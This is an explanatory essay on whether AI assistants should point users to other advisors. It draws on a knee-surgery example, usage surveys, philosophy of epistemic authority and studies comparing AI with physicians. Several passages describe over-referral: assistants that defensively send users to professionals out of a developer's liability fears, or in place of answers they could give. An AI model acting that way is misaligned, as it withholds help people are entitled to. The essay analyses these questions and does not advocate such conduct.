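# Should an AI Accept Being One Advisor Among Many Rather Than a User's Sole Source?

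## What it means for an AI to be one advisor among many

About half of American adults now use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and many ask it medical, financial and personal questions that they might once have taken to a professional or a friend. Sometimes the assistant is the only advisor a person consults before forming a belief or acting, which makes it that person's *sole source* on the question. The companies that build assistants can influence how often this happens. They can train an assistant only to answer, or also to mention other people or sources worth consulting when that would help. Pointing a user to a particular outside source is a *referral*, and an assistant that makes referrals wherever a further source would help the user practises *plural sourcing*. People disagree about whether assistants should do this, and how often.

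Suppose a woman has torn the cartilage in her knee and a surgeon has offered to operate. She describes the injury to an AI assistant and asks whether to have the surgery. She doesn't plan to ask anyone else, and she will follow the assistant's advice.

The assistant could send her to documents, such as a clinical guideline or a trial that compared surgery with physiotherapy. These are free and their wording doesn't depend on how she phrases her question, but they take time to read and she has to be able to understand them. It could send her to a human expert. A second surgeon or a physiotherapist can examine the knee, which the assistant cannot do, though she may have to wait weeks for the appointment and pay for it. Or it could suggest that she put the same question to another company's assistant, which takes a minute. How much she learns depends on whether the two systems tend to make the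 same mistakes, and the company that built the first one has an obvious commercial reason not to send her to a competitor.

An assistant can do several other things that resemble referral but are not. A balanced answer gives a patient the case for surgery and the case for physiotherapy, but a single system has still chosen which considerations to include, and she has no way to notice if it left one out. A citation comes closer, because she can check the assistant's advice against the guideline it links. But the assistant has already used that guideline in its answer, whereas a referral may lead her to a source that disagrees. A refusal gives her no answer, and the standard advice to consult a healthcare professional names nobody, gives her no question to ask, and would be the same for a minor complaint such as a blister.

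For the knee patient, a useful referral would be more specific. The assistant might give its own opinion, then suggest that she ask a surgeon who will not be performing the operation whether her kind of tear tends to settle without surgery. An assistant can also be guilty of *over-referral*, which means sending a user elsewhere when the benefit doesn't justify the effort or expense, or instead of giving an answer it could have given.

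### Epistemic dependence

It is reasonable to rely on someone else's judgment about a knee problem. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it makes sense only to people with long training.

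In Hardwig's formula for the layperson's position, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe some proposition *p*. B's reasons concern whether A has done the necessary work, which B may be unable to do, judge, or even follow. Hardwig argues that B is still rational to believe *p*, since otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would count as irrational. Experts depend on one another in the same way. His example is a physics paper reporting an experiment that took many years of combined labour. It has 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given figure in the paper was produced. Holding a belief on the strength of reasons that one cannot fully check is called *epistemic dependence*.

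Hardwig denies that B's reasons are evidence for *p*. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that claim but accepts that experts depend on one another. If an expert's word does count as evidence, a second opinion that agrees with it can add to that evidence.

Suppose the knee patient begins to doubt her surgeon. By Hardwig's reasoning, she cannot settle the doubt alone, because she would need to know what surgeons know, but she can ask other doctors about the surgeon. Hardwig doesn't think this makes her independent. "I have only extended and refined this reliance," he writes. He is right that she still depends on experts, but his own discussion of when a layperson may refuse to defer shows why the refinement is worth having. She may refuse if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such charges matter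 much less among peers, who can test one another's arguments and will find out a biased colleague. A layperson with a single advisor benefits from that testing only if it has already happened out of her sight, but a second advisor can do some of it for her.

A user who consults several advisors may find that they disagree. Hardwig grants that a layperson facing divided experts has no rational way to choose between them unless she can somehow rank them and follow the best. Otherwise she must suspend belief or choose on admittedly nonrational grounds. He insists that she should not make her own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. This makes it harder to justify referring her to some documents. A guideline that states a recommendation gives her another authority to defer to, but a stack of trial reports leaves her to judge the evidence herself, which Hardwig thinks she will do badly.

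It is also unclear where an assistant fits in Hardwig's scheme. His expert has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry. The assistant has not examined any knees or run any trials, so on this question it is more like the well-informed acquaintance he mentions in passing, who knows more than the layperson and can direct her to someone who knows more still. Even so, an assistant that has absorbed the whole literature on knee surgery might well be right more often than a particular surgeon.

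### How many people ask, and what they ask for

In June 2026, 51 percent of US adults told the Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation, that they use AI chatbots. In February, 49 percent said so in the more detailed survey behind Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 24 percent were daily users. A fifth of adults used chatbots for medical advice and a tenth for emotional support or advice. ChatGPT was the most widely used, with 44 percent of adults, followed by Gemini with 24 and Copilot with 17. The shares for the seven chatbots Pew listed add up to 116 percent of adults, so people who use chatbots use more than two on average. Pew did not ask whether they ask more than one chatbot the same question.

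Pollsters have covered health best. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 25 percent of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 22 percent to learn about treatments and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. A May 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 29 percent of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier (KFF, 2026).

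These figures show how many people ask. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked at what kind of help they ask for. LLMs, or large language models, are the systems underneath the assistants, and by "oracle" the researchers mean an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. They sorted such questions into four tasks. Within each task a user can ask the model to supply the judgment, which is oracle use, or ask for help in reaching one. Applied to the knee patient, the scheme looks like this:

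| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep putting off this operation?" | Contextualizer: "What are common reasons for putting off an operation?" |
| Normative judgment | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable to turn my surgeon down?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see turning a surgeon down?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "Should I have the surgery?" | Strategist: "What are my options, and what does each involve?" |
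| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write to my sister that I've decided against it." | Editor: "Here's my message to my sister. Make it warmer." |

Whether an advisor acts as an oracle is separate from whether it is the user's sole source. If the patient asked five advisors "Should I have the surgery?", each would be acting as an oracle. If she instead asked one assistant to list her options and chose from that list without consulting anyone else, the assistant would be her sole source even though it had decided nothing for her. The study therefore addresses only half of the problem, whether users hand over their judgment, and not how many advisors they hand it to.

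Cheng and colleagues used two sets of data. The first contained about 68,000 prompts from public collections. Most came from WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and the rest from ThoughtTrace, a smaller set gathered in 2026. The second contained 140,834 messages from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories, some dating back to December 2022. A language model labelled every message. On a test sample with nine possible labels, it agreed with each of two human annotators a little over 70 percent of the time.

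In both public collections, more than 90 percent of the messages about understanding people or making normative judgments took the oracle form. Messages about choosing an action, the knee patient's task, were more evenly split, at 44 and 45 percent. In WildChat, the overall oracle share did not change significantly over time, though requests for interpretation and evaluation grew relative to other personal questions and requests for options shrank. For a given donor, the odds that a personal question took the oracle form rose by about 40 percent a year. Oracle requests stayed flat as a share of everything the donors typed, partly because they asked for less ghost-writing. But the donors sent twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle requests more than doubled annually. These fifty-two donors already used chatbots heavily and agreed to upload their histories, so they do not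 represent the public, and the models were also changing over the same years.

Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their own most frequent role. They tended to overstate how often they asked for help with thinking and understate how often they asked for answers. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they meant to use AI less as an oracle. When the researchers asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an even balance between direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned toward being told what to do.

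People may not choose in the moment what they say they want over the long run. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to give less oracular replies and showed people these replies beside the originals. People preferred the less oracular reply 46 percent of the time. When asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53 percent of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. A developer who trains on users' immediate approval would therefore have a mild incentive to keep replies oracular.

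### Acting without a second opinion

Cheng and colleagues measured what people asked but did not track what they did with the answers. The only evidence on that comes from surveys, few of which include a direct question about it.

An earlier KFF (2026) poll, from February and March, comes closest. Of the adults who had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year, 58 percent later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, 42 percent did. Because 29 percent of all adults had used AI for physical health, around 12 percent of all adults used it and did not follow up. Among people aged 18 to 29, 21 percent did so. These people did not necessarily act on AI alone. Someone who looked up a rash that then faded had nothing to follow up, and someone reading about a diagnosis may have already seen a doctor. Most adults also used other sources, with 80 percent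 having sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68 percent from a search engine.

Some of the people who skipped the doctor did not have a regular one. Among users under 30, 38 percent told KFF that a major reason they turned to AI was not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment. Referring them to a physician does little to help. PBS News describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth taking time off to see a doctor.

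Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked about checking more directly in a smaller survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*. Of the 297 online crowd workers they questioned, 63 had used chatbots for health. Twelve of the 63 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media, but a sample of 63 chatbot users is too small for either comparison to be strong evidence.

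Uswitch, a British price-comparison and switching service, reported in August 2026 that 18 percent of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. Among Gen Z, people now roughly in their teens and twenties, the figure was 40 percent. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), which carried the findings, gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, and Uswitch has a commercial reason to publicise the dangers of not comparing. Even so, its 18 percent for all personal advice in Britain is not very far from KFF's figure of about 12 percent for physical health in the United States.

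These are all self-reports, and the donors' mistakes about their chat histories are a reason to treat them with care. Still, it seems safe to conclude that most people who consult an assistant about their health also have other advisors, and that a sizeable minority, larger among the young, sometimes act on the assistant's advice alone.

The knee patient belongs to that minority. There are three main positions on what the assistant owes her. On the *single-advisor* view, she should find the most reliable advisor she can and follow its verdict, perhaps letting it replace her own reasoning, which philosophers call preemption. If the assistant is that advisor, it should not send her elsewhere. On the *plural-sourcing* view, the assistant should give its opinion and also direct her to a source that could catch its mistakes, because she can't catch them herself. On the *competition* view, the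 assistant should just answer as well as it can, because she is free to ask anyone else and rival companies are eager to answer her.

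## The case for relying on the single best advisor

On the single-advisor view, if the knee patient has already asked the most reliable advisor she can reach, a less reliable second opinion mainly gives her a chance to replace a good answer with a worse one. Philosophers have built a theory of authority on this idea, and some conclude that she should also stop weighing the question herself.

### From shares to beliefs

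The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the basic argument in 1986 with a case about an investor. She has to decide whether to sell certain shares, and all she knows about the financial expert advising her is that he makes the right decision more often than she does. She could treat his advice as one consideration among several and sometimes follow her own view instead. Keren explains in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that she would then match the expert's lower error rate only when she follows him. To bring her errors down to his level overall, she has to follow him every time. In Raz's terms, the advice *preempts* her own reasons, so she does not weigh it against them.

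Raz was mainly interested in laws and governments, but he thought his *normal justification thesis* also applied to expert advice about what to believe. The thesis holds that one person has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the first's directives than by acting on those reasons directly. In a passage quoted in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler 2014), Raz says that anyone who doesn't let expert advice preempt her own view of the evidence gets no benefit from it. This goes too far, because an investor who gives the expert heavy weight still does better than one who ignores him, though worse than one who always defers.

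Linda Zagzebski worked out a version for belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, describes the steps, which go roughly like this:

1. A person has to trust her own faculties, because she can't check them without using them.
2. Other people's faculties are much like hers, so to be consistent she has to trust them too, at least to begin with.
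3. In some areas she can tell, on careful reflection, that another person is more likely to reach the truth than she is.
4. In those areas she should let that person's belief replace her own reasons, because merely adding it to them would worsen her record.

Baril doubts the second step, from trusting yourself to trusting others with similar faculties. Zagzebski thinks self-trust is rational because it spares a person inner conflict. Baril compares this to trusting yourself because someone will give you a cupcake for it. That reward would give you no reason to trust a neighbour whose faculties are just like yours, and Baril thinks the same is true of avoiding inner conflict. The knee patient can skip this step if she has independent evidence that the assistant is usually right. She also doesn't need to settle whether it has a mind, since Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems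 as authorities.

McMyler has a different worry. A command can give someone a reason to disregard her other reasons for acting, but he doesn't see how anything could give her a similar reason about what to believe. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, has a good answer. Suppose Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. The colleague has given Fred a reason to stop using the widgets' appearance as evidence of their colour, however vivid it is, without giving him evidence that they are some other colour. Grundmann thinks an expert's verdict likewise gives a layperson a reason to stop relying on her own reasons.

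He argues that a layperson who weighs her own evidence alongside the expert's verdict will end up at least slightly more or less confident than the expert. He thinks this difference is probably a mistake, because the expert has already considered her evidence and is better at weighing it. She may, for example, count the same evidence twice. The knee patient would do this if a guideline favouring physiotherapy made her less sure of the assistant's advice to operate, when the assistant had already taken that guideline into account.

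Grundmann adds three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on something outside his expertise, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. He considers exceptions unusual, but with an AI assistant the first condition will often fail. The assistant has only what the patient types, which may leave out how her knee feels on the stairs. A preemptionist would tell her to include more detail and would want the assistant to ask her questions before giving a verdict.

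### What a weaker second opinion adds

Raz and Zagzebski compare an advisor with the layperson's own judgment. The same reasoning applies to a second advisor. Suppose the assistant correctly answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions like "Should I have the surgery?" and a second advisor correctly answers 70. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the second advisor is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the assistant gets wrong than on the rest.

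| | Second advisor right | Second advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Assistant wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The two advisors disagree on 34 questions, and the assistant is right on 27 of those, or 79 percent. An ideal user who hears both therefore always follows the assistant. She gets 90 answers right, as many as if she had consulted only the assistant. A user who picks at random when the advisors disagree gets the 63 that both get right plus half of the 34, for a total of 80. That is 10 fewer than she would get from the assistant alone, even though she took the trouble to consult both.

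On the *total evidence view*, an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh with all the others. Someone who holds this view would make the same choices here as the preemptionist and would differ only about how confident to be. By the same arithmetic, however, the assistant would more likely be wrong than right if three advisors of the weaker kind, all with independent errors, agreed with one another and contradicted it.

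Keren accepts preemption but thinks that Raz's argument cannot establish it for beliefs. The investor has to sell or not sell, while a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If she does so whenever the expert contradicts her, she can make fewer errors than the expert. She can also suspend judgment when two advisors disagree. On 100 questions, a patient who follows the assistant alone will have 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. If she believes only what both advisors tell her, she will have 63 true beliefs, 3 false ones and 34 open questions. She avoids 7 false beliefs but gives up 27 true ones, which makes sense only if a false belief is at least about four times as bad as a true one is good.

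But the knee patient has to choose, because putting off the decision means not having the surgery for now, just as an investor who can't decide keeps her shares. So Raz's argument fits the patient's choice better than it fits her beliefs. As Keren points out in a footnote, though, the argument also assumes, roughly, that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. An unnecessary operation may be much worse than a missed one.

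Suppose that, before the patient asks anyone, surgery has a 50 percent chance of being right for her, and that each advisor is equally accurate whether or not it is right. If the assistant recommends surgery, she can be 90 percent confident in it. That is enough to go ahead unless an unnecessary operation would be more than nine times as bad as a missed one. If the second advisor then disagrees, her confidence falls to 79 percent and that limit falls from nine times to about four. A patient who considers an unnecessary operation six times as bad should therefore accept surgery on the assistant's word alone but refuse it if the second advisor disagrees. The second opinion is worth having for her, even though the assistant is still more likely to be right. This is a gap in the single-advisor argument, and it matters most for decisions that are hard to undo.

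### How AI advice compares with professional advice

There is now evidence that an AI system can be a more reliable medical advisor than a physician. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on about 150 primary-care cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, physicians scored 66.9 for their choice of diagnostic tests, while Google's Gemini scored 72.1, OpenAI's GPT 80.5 and Anthropic's Opus 90.3. For initial treatment, physicians scored 61.2, Gemini 62.9 and Opus 86.6. The physicians' work was rated poor or very poor in 20.7 percent of cases, compared with 14.0 percent for Gemini and 4.7 percent for Opus.

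One of the five systems, Doctorina, is built for clinical use, and Opus did about as well. A patient may not need a specialised medical product to get advice this good. The scale was exploratory, and it rates how well someone managed a case, so a score of 90 does not mean Opus is right 90 percent of the time.

Microsoft has tested its MAI-DxO system on harder cases. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) puts its success rate at 83 percent. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), the study was peer-reviewed and the system chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

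These were simulated cases, in which the system worked step by step and chose tests as it went. The knee patient's assistant can suggest a scan, but it won't have the results until she gets one. The comparison was also with generalists, who in practice would refer many such patients to a specialist. Still, the design Revell describes supports the single-advisor view in one respect. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts, so a patient who consulted it alone would get an answer that had already been through something like a discussion.

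All of this evidence concerns diagnosis and treatment, so it doesn't show whether someone should trust an assistant over an accountant or a lawyer. It also measures the quality of the advice, not what patients do with it. Within medicine, though, when an assistant that outperforms the average doctor tells a user to check its diagnosis with one, it may be sending her to a weaker advisor, unless the doctor can do something the assistant can't, such as examine her.

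### What referrals cost

A referral can do harm even if the user handles it perfectly. In the example above, sending all 100 users to the second advisor produces no additional right answers, and each user spends time and often money on it. If the second advisor is a surgeon with a waiting list, the patient may also wait for weeks in pain.

Some users have nobody else to ask, like the younger adults in KFF's poll who turned to AI because they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. If an assistant only tells such a person to see a doctor, she may get no advice at all. A referral also doesn't help someone who is asking whether an ailment is worth taking a day off to see a doctor.

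Frequent referrals may also weaken the important ones. A user who sees the same advice to consult a professional under every answer will probably stop reading it, and then miss it when they ask about chest pain.

A cautious company will tend to have its assistant refer users to professionals more often than those users would want. If the assistant gives bad medical advice, its developer or operator may face a lawsuit and bad publicity. If it sends a thousand people to appointments they didn't need, those people lose time and money, and few of them will complain. One way to spot a defensive referral is to ask whether the company would still want the assistant to make it if nobody could sue.

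These arguments count against referring by habit, but not against telling the knee patient to ask an uninvolved surgeon one particular question if the answer might change what she does. Supporters of plural sourcing can accept all of these arguments, since they want referrals only where another source would help. The two sides disagree about how often one would.

### Whether a layperson can tell who is best

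So far the patient has known that her assistant is the better advisor, but in practice she would have to find this out. Raz required that people be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that they usually can. She argues that a person may have good reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without having good reason to believe that it is.

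A user also isn't justified in believing the assistant just because it is the best advisor available. Keren imagines an ignorant student, Al, who knows that he will probably get a question wrong and that Sue, a sophomore, is only slightly less likely to. Al does best by copying Sue's answer, but he isn't justified in believing it. Keren argues that he would need reason to think she has good grounds for it.

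Preemptionists can reply that the patient doesn't need to understand knees to look up how often an advisor has been right, just as she doesn't need to know meteorology to trust a weather forecaster. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, that trust in an AI system should rest partly on demonstrable competence.

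This reply is sound, but the available records are hard for a layperson to use. In the primary-care study, Opus beat Gemini by 18 points on the choice of tests, while Gemini beat the physicians by only 5. A patient who has read that AI outperforms doctors may not know how her own assistant did, and developers replace their models often enough that last year's result may not apply. The single-advisor view is also awkward for the companies, because if a rival's assistant is better at knee problems, their own assistant ought to refer her to it and stop advising her about her knee.

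Suppose a patient's chosen doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a patient who has set aside all her own reasons has none left for rejecting this advice. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks she can't base that decision on medical reasons that the doctor's verdict has already preempted. In his view, she may use only reasons from outside medicine, such as the physical impossibility of swallowing that many pills.

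Grundmann adds that advice can sound absurd and still be correct. Adding 12 metres to a rope fitted tightly around the equator would let it hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, which few people would guess. A patient who rejected all advice that sounded wrong to her would sometimes reject correct advice.

Grundmann's reply deals with extreme cases, but more ordinary errors are harder. If an assistant recommends four tablets when the safe dose is two, a pharmacist would notice at once, but a patient couldn't recognize the error from anything they know outside medicine. A patient who follows Grundmann's advice and has no second source is relying on the assistant to make such mistakes very rarely.

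### Reliability that varies by question

The 90 percent figure is an average, so it can hide poor performance on some kinds of questions. Suppose the assistant gets 78 of 80 routine questions right but only 12 of 20 that depend on a physical examination, for 90 overall. An advisor who is right 70 percent of the time on every kind of question would get 14 of those 20. A user who asked the assistant the routine questions and the other advisor the rest would get 92 right answers, more than she would get from either alone.

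Preemptionists can fairly reply that they never claimed one advisor is best at everything. Grundmann defines expertise relative to a domain and a method. An astronomer can predict when a comet will return far better than a layperson can, but she is no better at seeing with the naked eye that it has arrived. Similarly, the assistant may be the authority on what trials of knee surgery have found, and a physiotherapist the authority on how far a particular patient's knee will bend. The single-advisor view therefore implies that the assistant should refer questions outside what it does well, without offering a competing verdict.

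For this to work, someone has to notice which kind of question it is. The user is badly placed to do so. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that even trained professionals have trouble telling good AI advice from bad. The task therefore falls mostly to the assistant, which would have to recognise the limits of its own competence.

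### Facts and values

The argument from accuracy works well for factual questions, such as whether a torn cartilage tends to settle without surgery. It works much less well for whether six months of recovery is worth the chance to run again, because that depends on how much the patient cares about running.

Raz's theory makes an exception for such cases. Under his *independence condition*, an authority is legitimate only on matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board, but the condition might fail for a member for whom making that choice was an important exercise of autonomy. Placani also sees a difficulty in applying the condition, because there may be no common scale for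 comparing the value of deciding well with that of deciding for oneself.

Zagzebski is less willing to make exceptions and extends epistemic authority to moral and religious questions. On her account, a person may defer if she judges that the resulting belief will survive her own careful reflection better than one she would reach alone. This gives the patient some protection, since she can drop a moral opinion she can't live with. Baril replies that, even by Zagzebski's standard, some people may do best to work out their most important beliefs for themselves, because understanding one's own reasons is part of living well.

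A preemptionist could concede Baril's point and still keep most of the theory. Grundmann already accepts that if a doctor concludes from a brain scan that a patient in terrible pain feels none, the patient may reject that claim, because she knows about her pain in a way the doctor can't. A patient considering knee surgery may have a similar advantage in knowing what she wants from her knee. The assistant could then be her authority on the likely results of surgery while she decides how much each result matters to her.

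Many users ask about facts and values together. A patient who asks "Should I have the surgery?" is asking for a single verdict on both. The chat records that Cheng and colleagues studied suggest that people often ask for a verdict on normative questions, where the case for deference is weakest. Sending them to more advisors would not fix this if those advisors also gave verdicts. The patient would still need someone to ask her what she wants to be able to do in a year, and a single assistant can do that.

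## The case for sending users to other sources

The knee patient's assistant is wrong on 10 questions in 100. She can't tell from its answer whether hers is one of them, because a mistaken recommendation to operate reads much like a correct one. Supporters of plural sourcing can accept that the assistant is her most reliable advisor, but they argue that she still needs a way to notice its mistakes and is unlikely to find one in its answer.

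### When to stop deferring to an AI system

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether the track-record argument for preemption carries over to AI. An AI system may be so far ahead of its user on some subject that it counts as an "artificial epistemic authority". Lange calls the view that preemption applies to such systems *AI preemptionism*. He sees the view's appeal, since an AI system in a narrow field doesn't get tired and can improve much faster than a human expert. But he thinks three standard objections to preemption are even stronger in the case of AI.

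One objection to preemption is that it leads to uncritical deference. Authorities make mistakes and sometimes overlook things a layperson knows. Lange worries that an AI system's good record will lead users to assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. For example, a patient who forgot to mention that her knee locks on the stairs may assume the assistant allowed for this. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning.

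Another objection is *entrenchment*. Someone who grew up trusting bad authorities will never escape them if she lets their verdicts replace her own reasons. Lange thinks AI makes escape harder, partly because AI systems can also shape what a person sees. A human expert who is out of his depth may hesitate, contradict himself or break the rules of his field, and a layperson can sometimes notice. Lange says AI systems don't show these signs of failure.

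The last objection, the *loss of one's own grounds*, is that a person who drops her reasons and adopts an authority's verdict may end up with a belief she cannot support. A human expert can usually give her some reasons to replace her own, but a system that returns only a verdict does not. Lange gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the case the system weighed most heavily, and who then stops using her own medical reasoning.

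Lange blames much of the extra danger on opacity, meaning that users can't see how the system reached its answer. This applies more to a program that labels a scan "cancer" than to a chat assistant, which will explain itself at length and can say when it is unsure. But explanations only partly solve the problem. Marchal and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident and may produce a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. The patient could read a fluent case for surgery that had little to do with why the assistant recommended it.

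*Of opaque oracles* argues that scientists' dependence on opaque AI raises no new difficulties for the theory of knowledge, using AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as its main case. But scientists can check a predicted shape against an experiment, while the knee patient can check her assistant's advice only by looking beyond the assistant. *Experts or Authorities?* questions Lange's starting point, arguing that the expert is the pair formed by an AI system and a person who has learned to use it well. If so, the patient might do better with a physician who uses AI skilfully than with the same AI at home.

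Lange applies the total evidence view to AI instead. In his version, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a proven record.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

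This is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, since Grundmann already makes exceptions for missing evidence and for experts who stray outside their field. The clearest practical addition is the clause about a conflicting authority, but a patient with a sole source can never use it, because she won't find out that a comparable authority disagrees. She will also struggle to learn about recurring errors or the limits of the system's domain unless the assistant volunteers them. Lange writes about what users should believe and doesn't tell assistants to make referrals, but his conditions give them a reason to.

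He also thinks conditional deference makes professionals less likely to lose their skills, because they keep looking for reasons to override the AI system, and that it gives human oversight a justification that doesn't depend on moral or political values. He concedes that few current systems would qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on their reliability and a way for users to tell when to stop deferring. The medical comparisons described earlier are evidence of accuracy, but they don't help a patient notice an error in her own case.

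### What a person can learn about her advisors

If the patient does consult a surgeon who disagrees with the assistant, she has to decide which of them to trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/two-experts problem. He thought Hardwig had left laypeople with little more than blind trust. Goldman replies that a novice may lack an expert's reasons but still have her own reasons for thinking one expert's case is better than another's. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use.

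| Evidence | With several advisors | With the assistant alone |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | She can see whether one advisor answers another's objections | She gets arguments, but nobody else replies to them |
| Agreement from other experts | She can find out how many take each side | She has the assistant's report of what others think |
| Appraisals by "meta-experts", including credentials | She can compare training and professional standing | She can look up test results for the model, if she knows which one she is using |
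| Interests and biases | She can ask who earns money from the operation | She can ask what the developer gains from its answer |
| Track record | She can compare past results | She can recall how earlier advice turned out |

A patient with a sole source can have some of this evidence, but very little that involves a comparison. The clearest example is the experts' arguments. She usually can't judge technical claims about cartilage, but Goldman suggests that she can watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other can't reply, that is some sign of greater expertise, although a skilled debater can fake it. An assistant can write out a debate between two surgeons, but it chooses what each surgeon's best reply is.

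An advisor's interests are often easier to discover, and they matter. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The assistant may look less biased than the surgeon, who is paid to operate. The patient can recognise the surgeon's interest without a second opinion, but that doesn't tell her what an unbiased advisor would have said.

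Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there will be able to check on the day. A layperson can likewise see whether a repaired air conditioner works. If someone keeps getting such things right in advance, the layperson can infer that they know something she doesn't.

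Agreement between experts is harder to interpret, and Goldman analyses it with probabilities. Suppose again that surgery starts with a 50 percent chance of being right for the patient, so that the assistant's recommendation raises it to 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. If a second advisor also recommends surgery, she should multiply the odds by

P(second recommends surgery | assistant does, and surgery is right) ÷ P(second recommends surgery | assistant does, and surgery is wrong).

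For an advisor who is right 70 percent of the time and whose errors are independent of the assistant's, this ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, which raises the odds to 21 to 1, or about 95 percent. For an advisor who repeats whatever the assistant says, the ratio is 1 ÷ 1, so the odds don't change. Goldman shows that they also don't change if the advisor copies the assistant only some of the time, provided the advisor copies its mistakes as readily as its correct answers.

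So a second advisor's agreement counts only if that advisor might have caught a mistake, either by examining the knee or by checking the assistant's reasoning for errors. In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that agreement without independence is always worthless. He could be right, because a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow, and that choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

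Goldman ends by asking what sort of "communicational intermediaries" could help novices trust experts for good reasons, and an assistant could be one. Marchal and colleagues imagine AI agents that help a layperson during a consultation by explaining jargon, checking the advice for conflicts of interest and suggesting probing questions. The patient could ask her surgeon these questions, and the assistant would then help her judge the surgeon's advice as well as giving its own.

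Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, wants AI to be "only one more intermediary among many". Writing about public misinformation, he prefers to have journalists, podcasters and campaigners challenge one another than to have an AI system police them all. He argues that relying on such a system is circular, because its designers can't know that the filter is reliable unless they know that the claims it blocks are misinformation, and to know that, they already need a reliable way to identify misinformation. A patient who checks her assistant's advice by asking the assistant whether it is sure has a similar problem, since she is relying on the source she is trying to check.

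### Whether laypeople can judge between experts

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's evidence for judging experts doesn't help people when they most need it. A well-prepared industry advocate can beat a real climate scientist in a debate. Counting how many experts agree helps only if they are suitably independent, but scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and only a specialist can tell how much reliance is too much. A novice who consults meta-experts must still choose which ones to trust. In lasting disputes, both sides can produce people with impressive credentials, and each accuses the other of financial motives.

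Levy thinks track records are often hard to interpret too. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but it doesn't show that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if the knee patient has the operation and recovers, she won't know whether her knee would have recovered without it.

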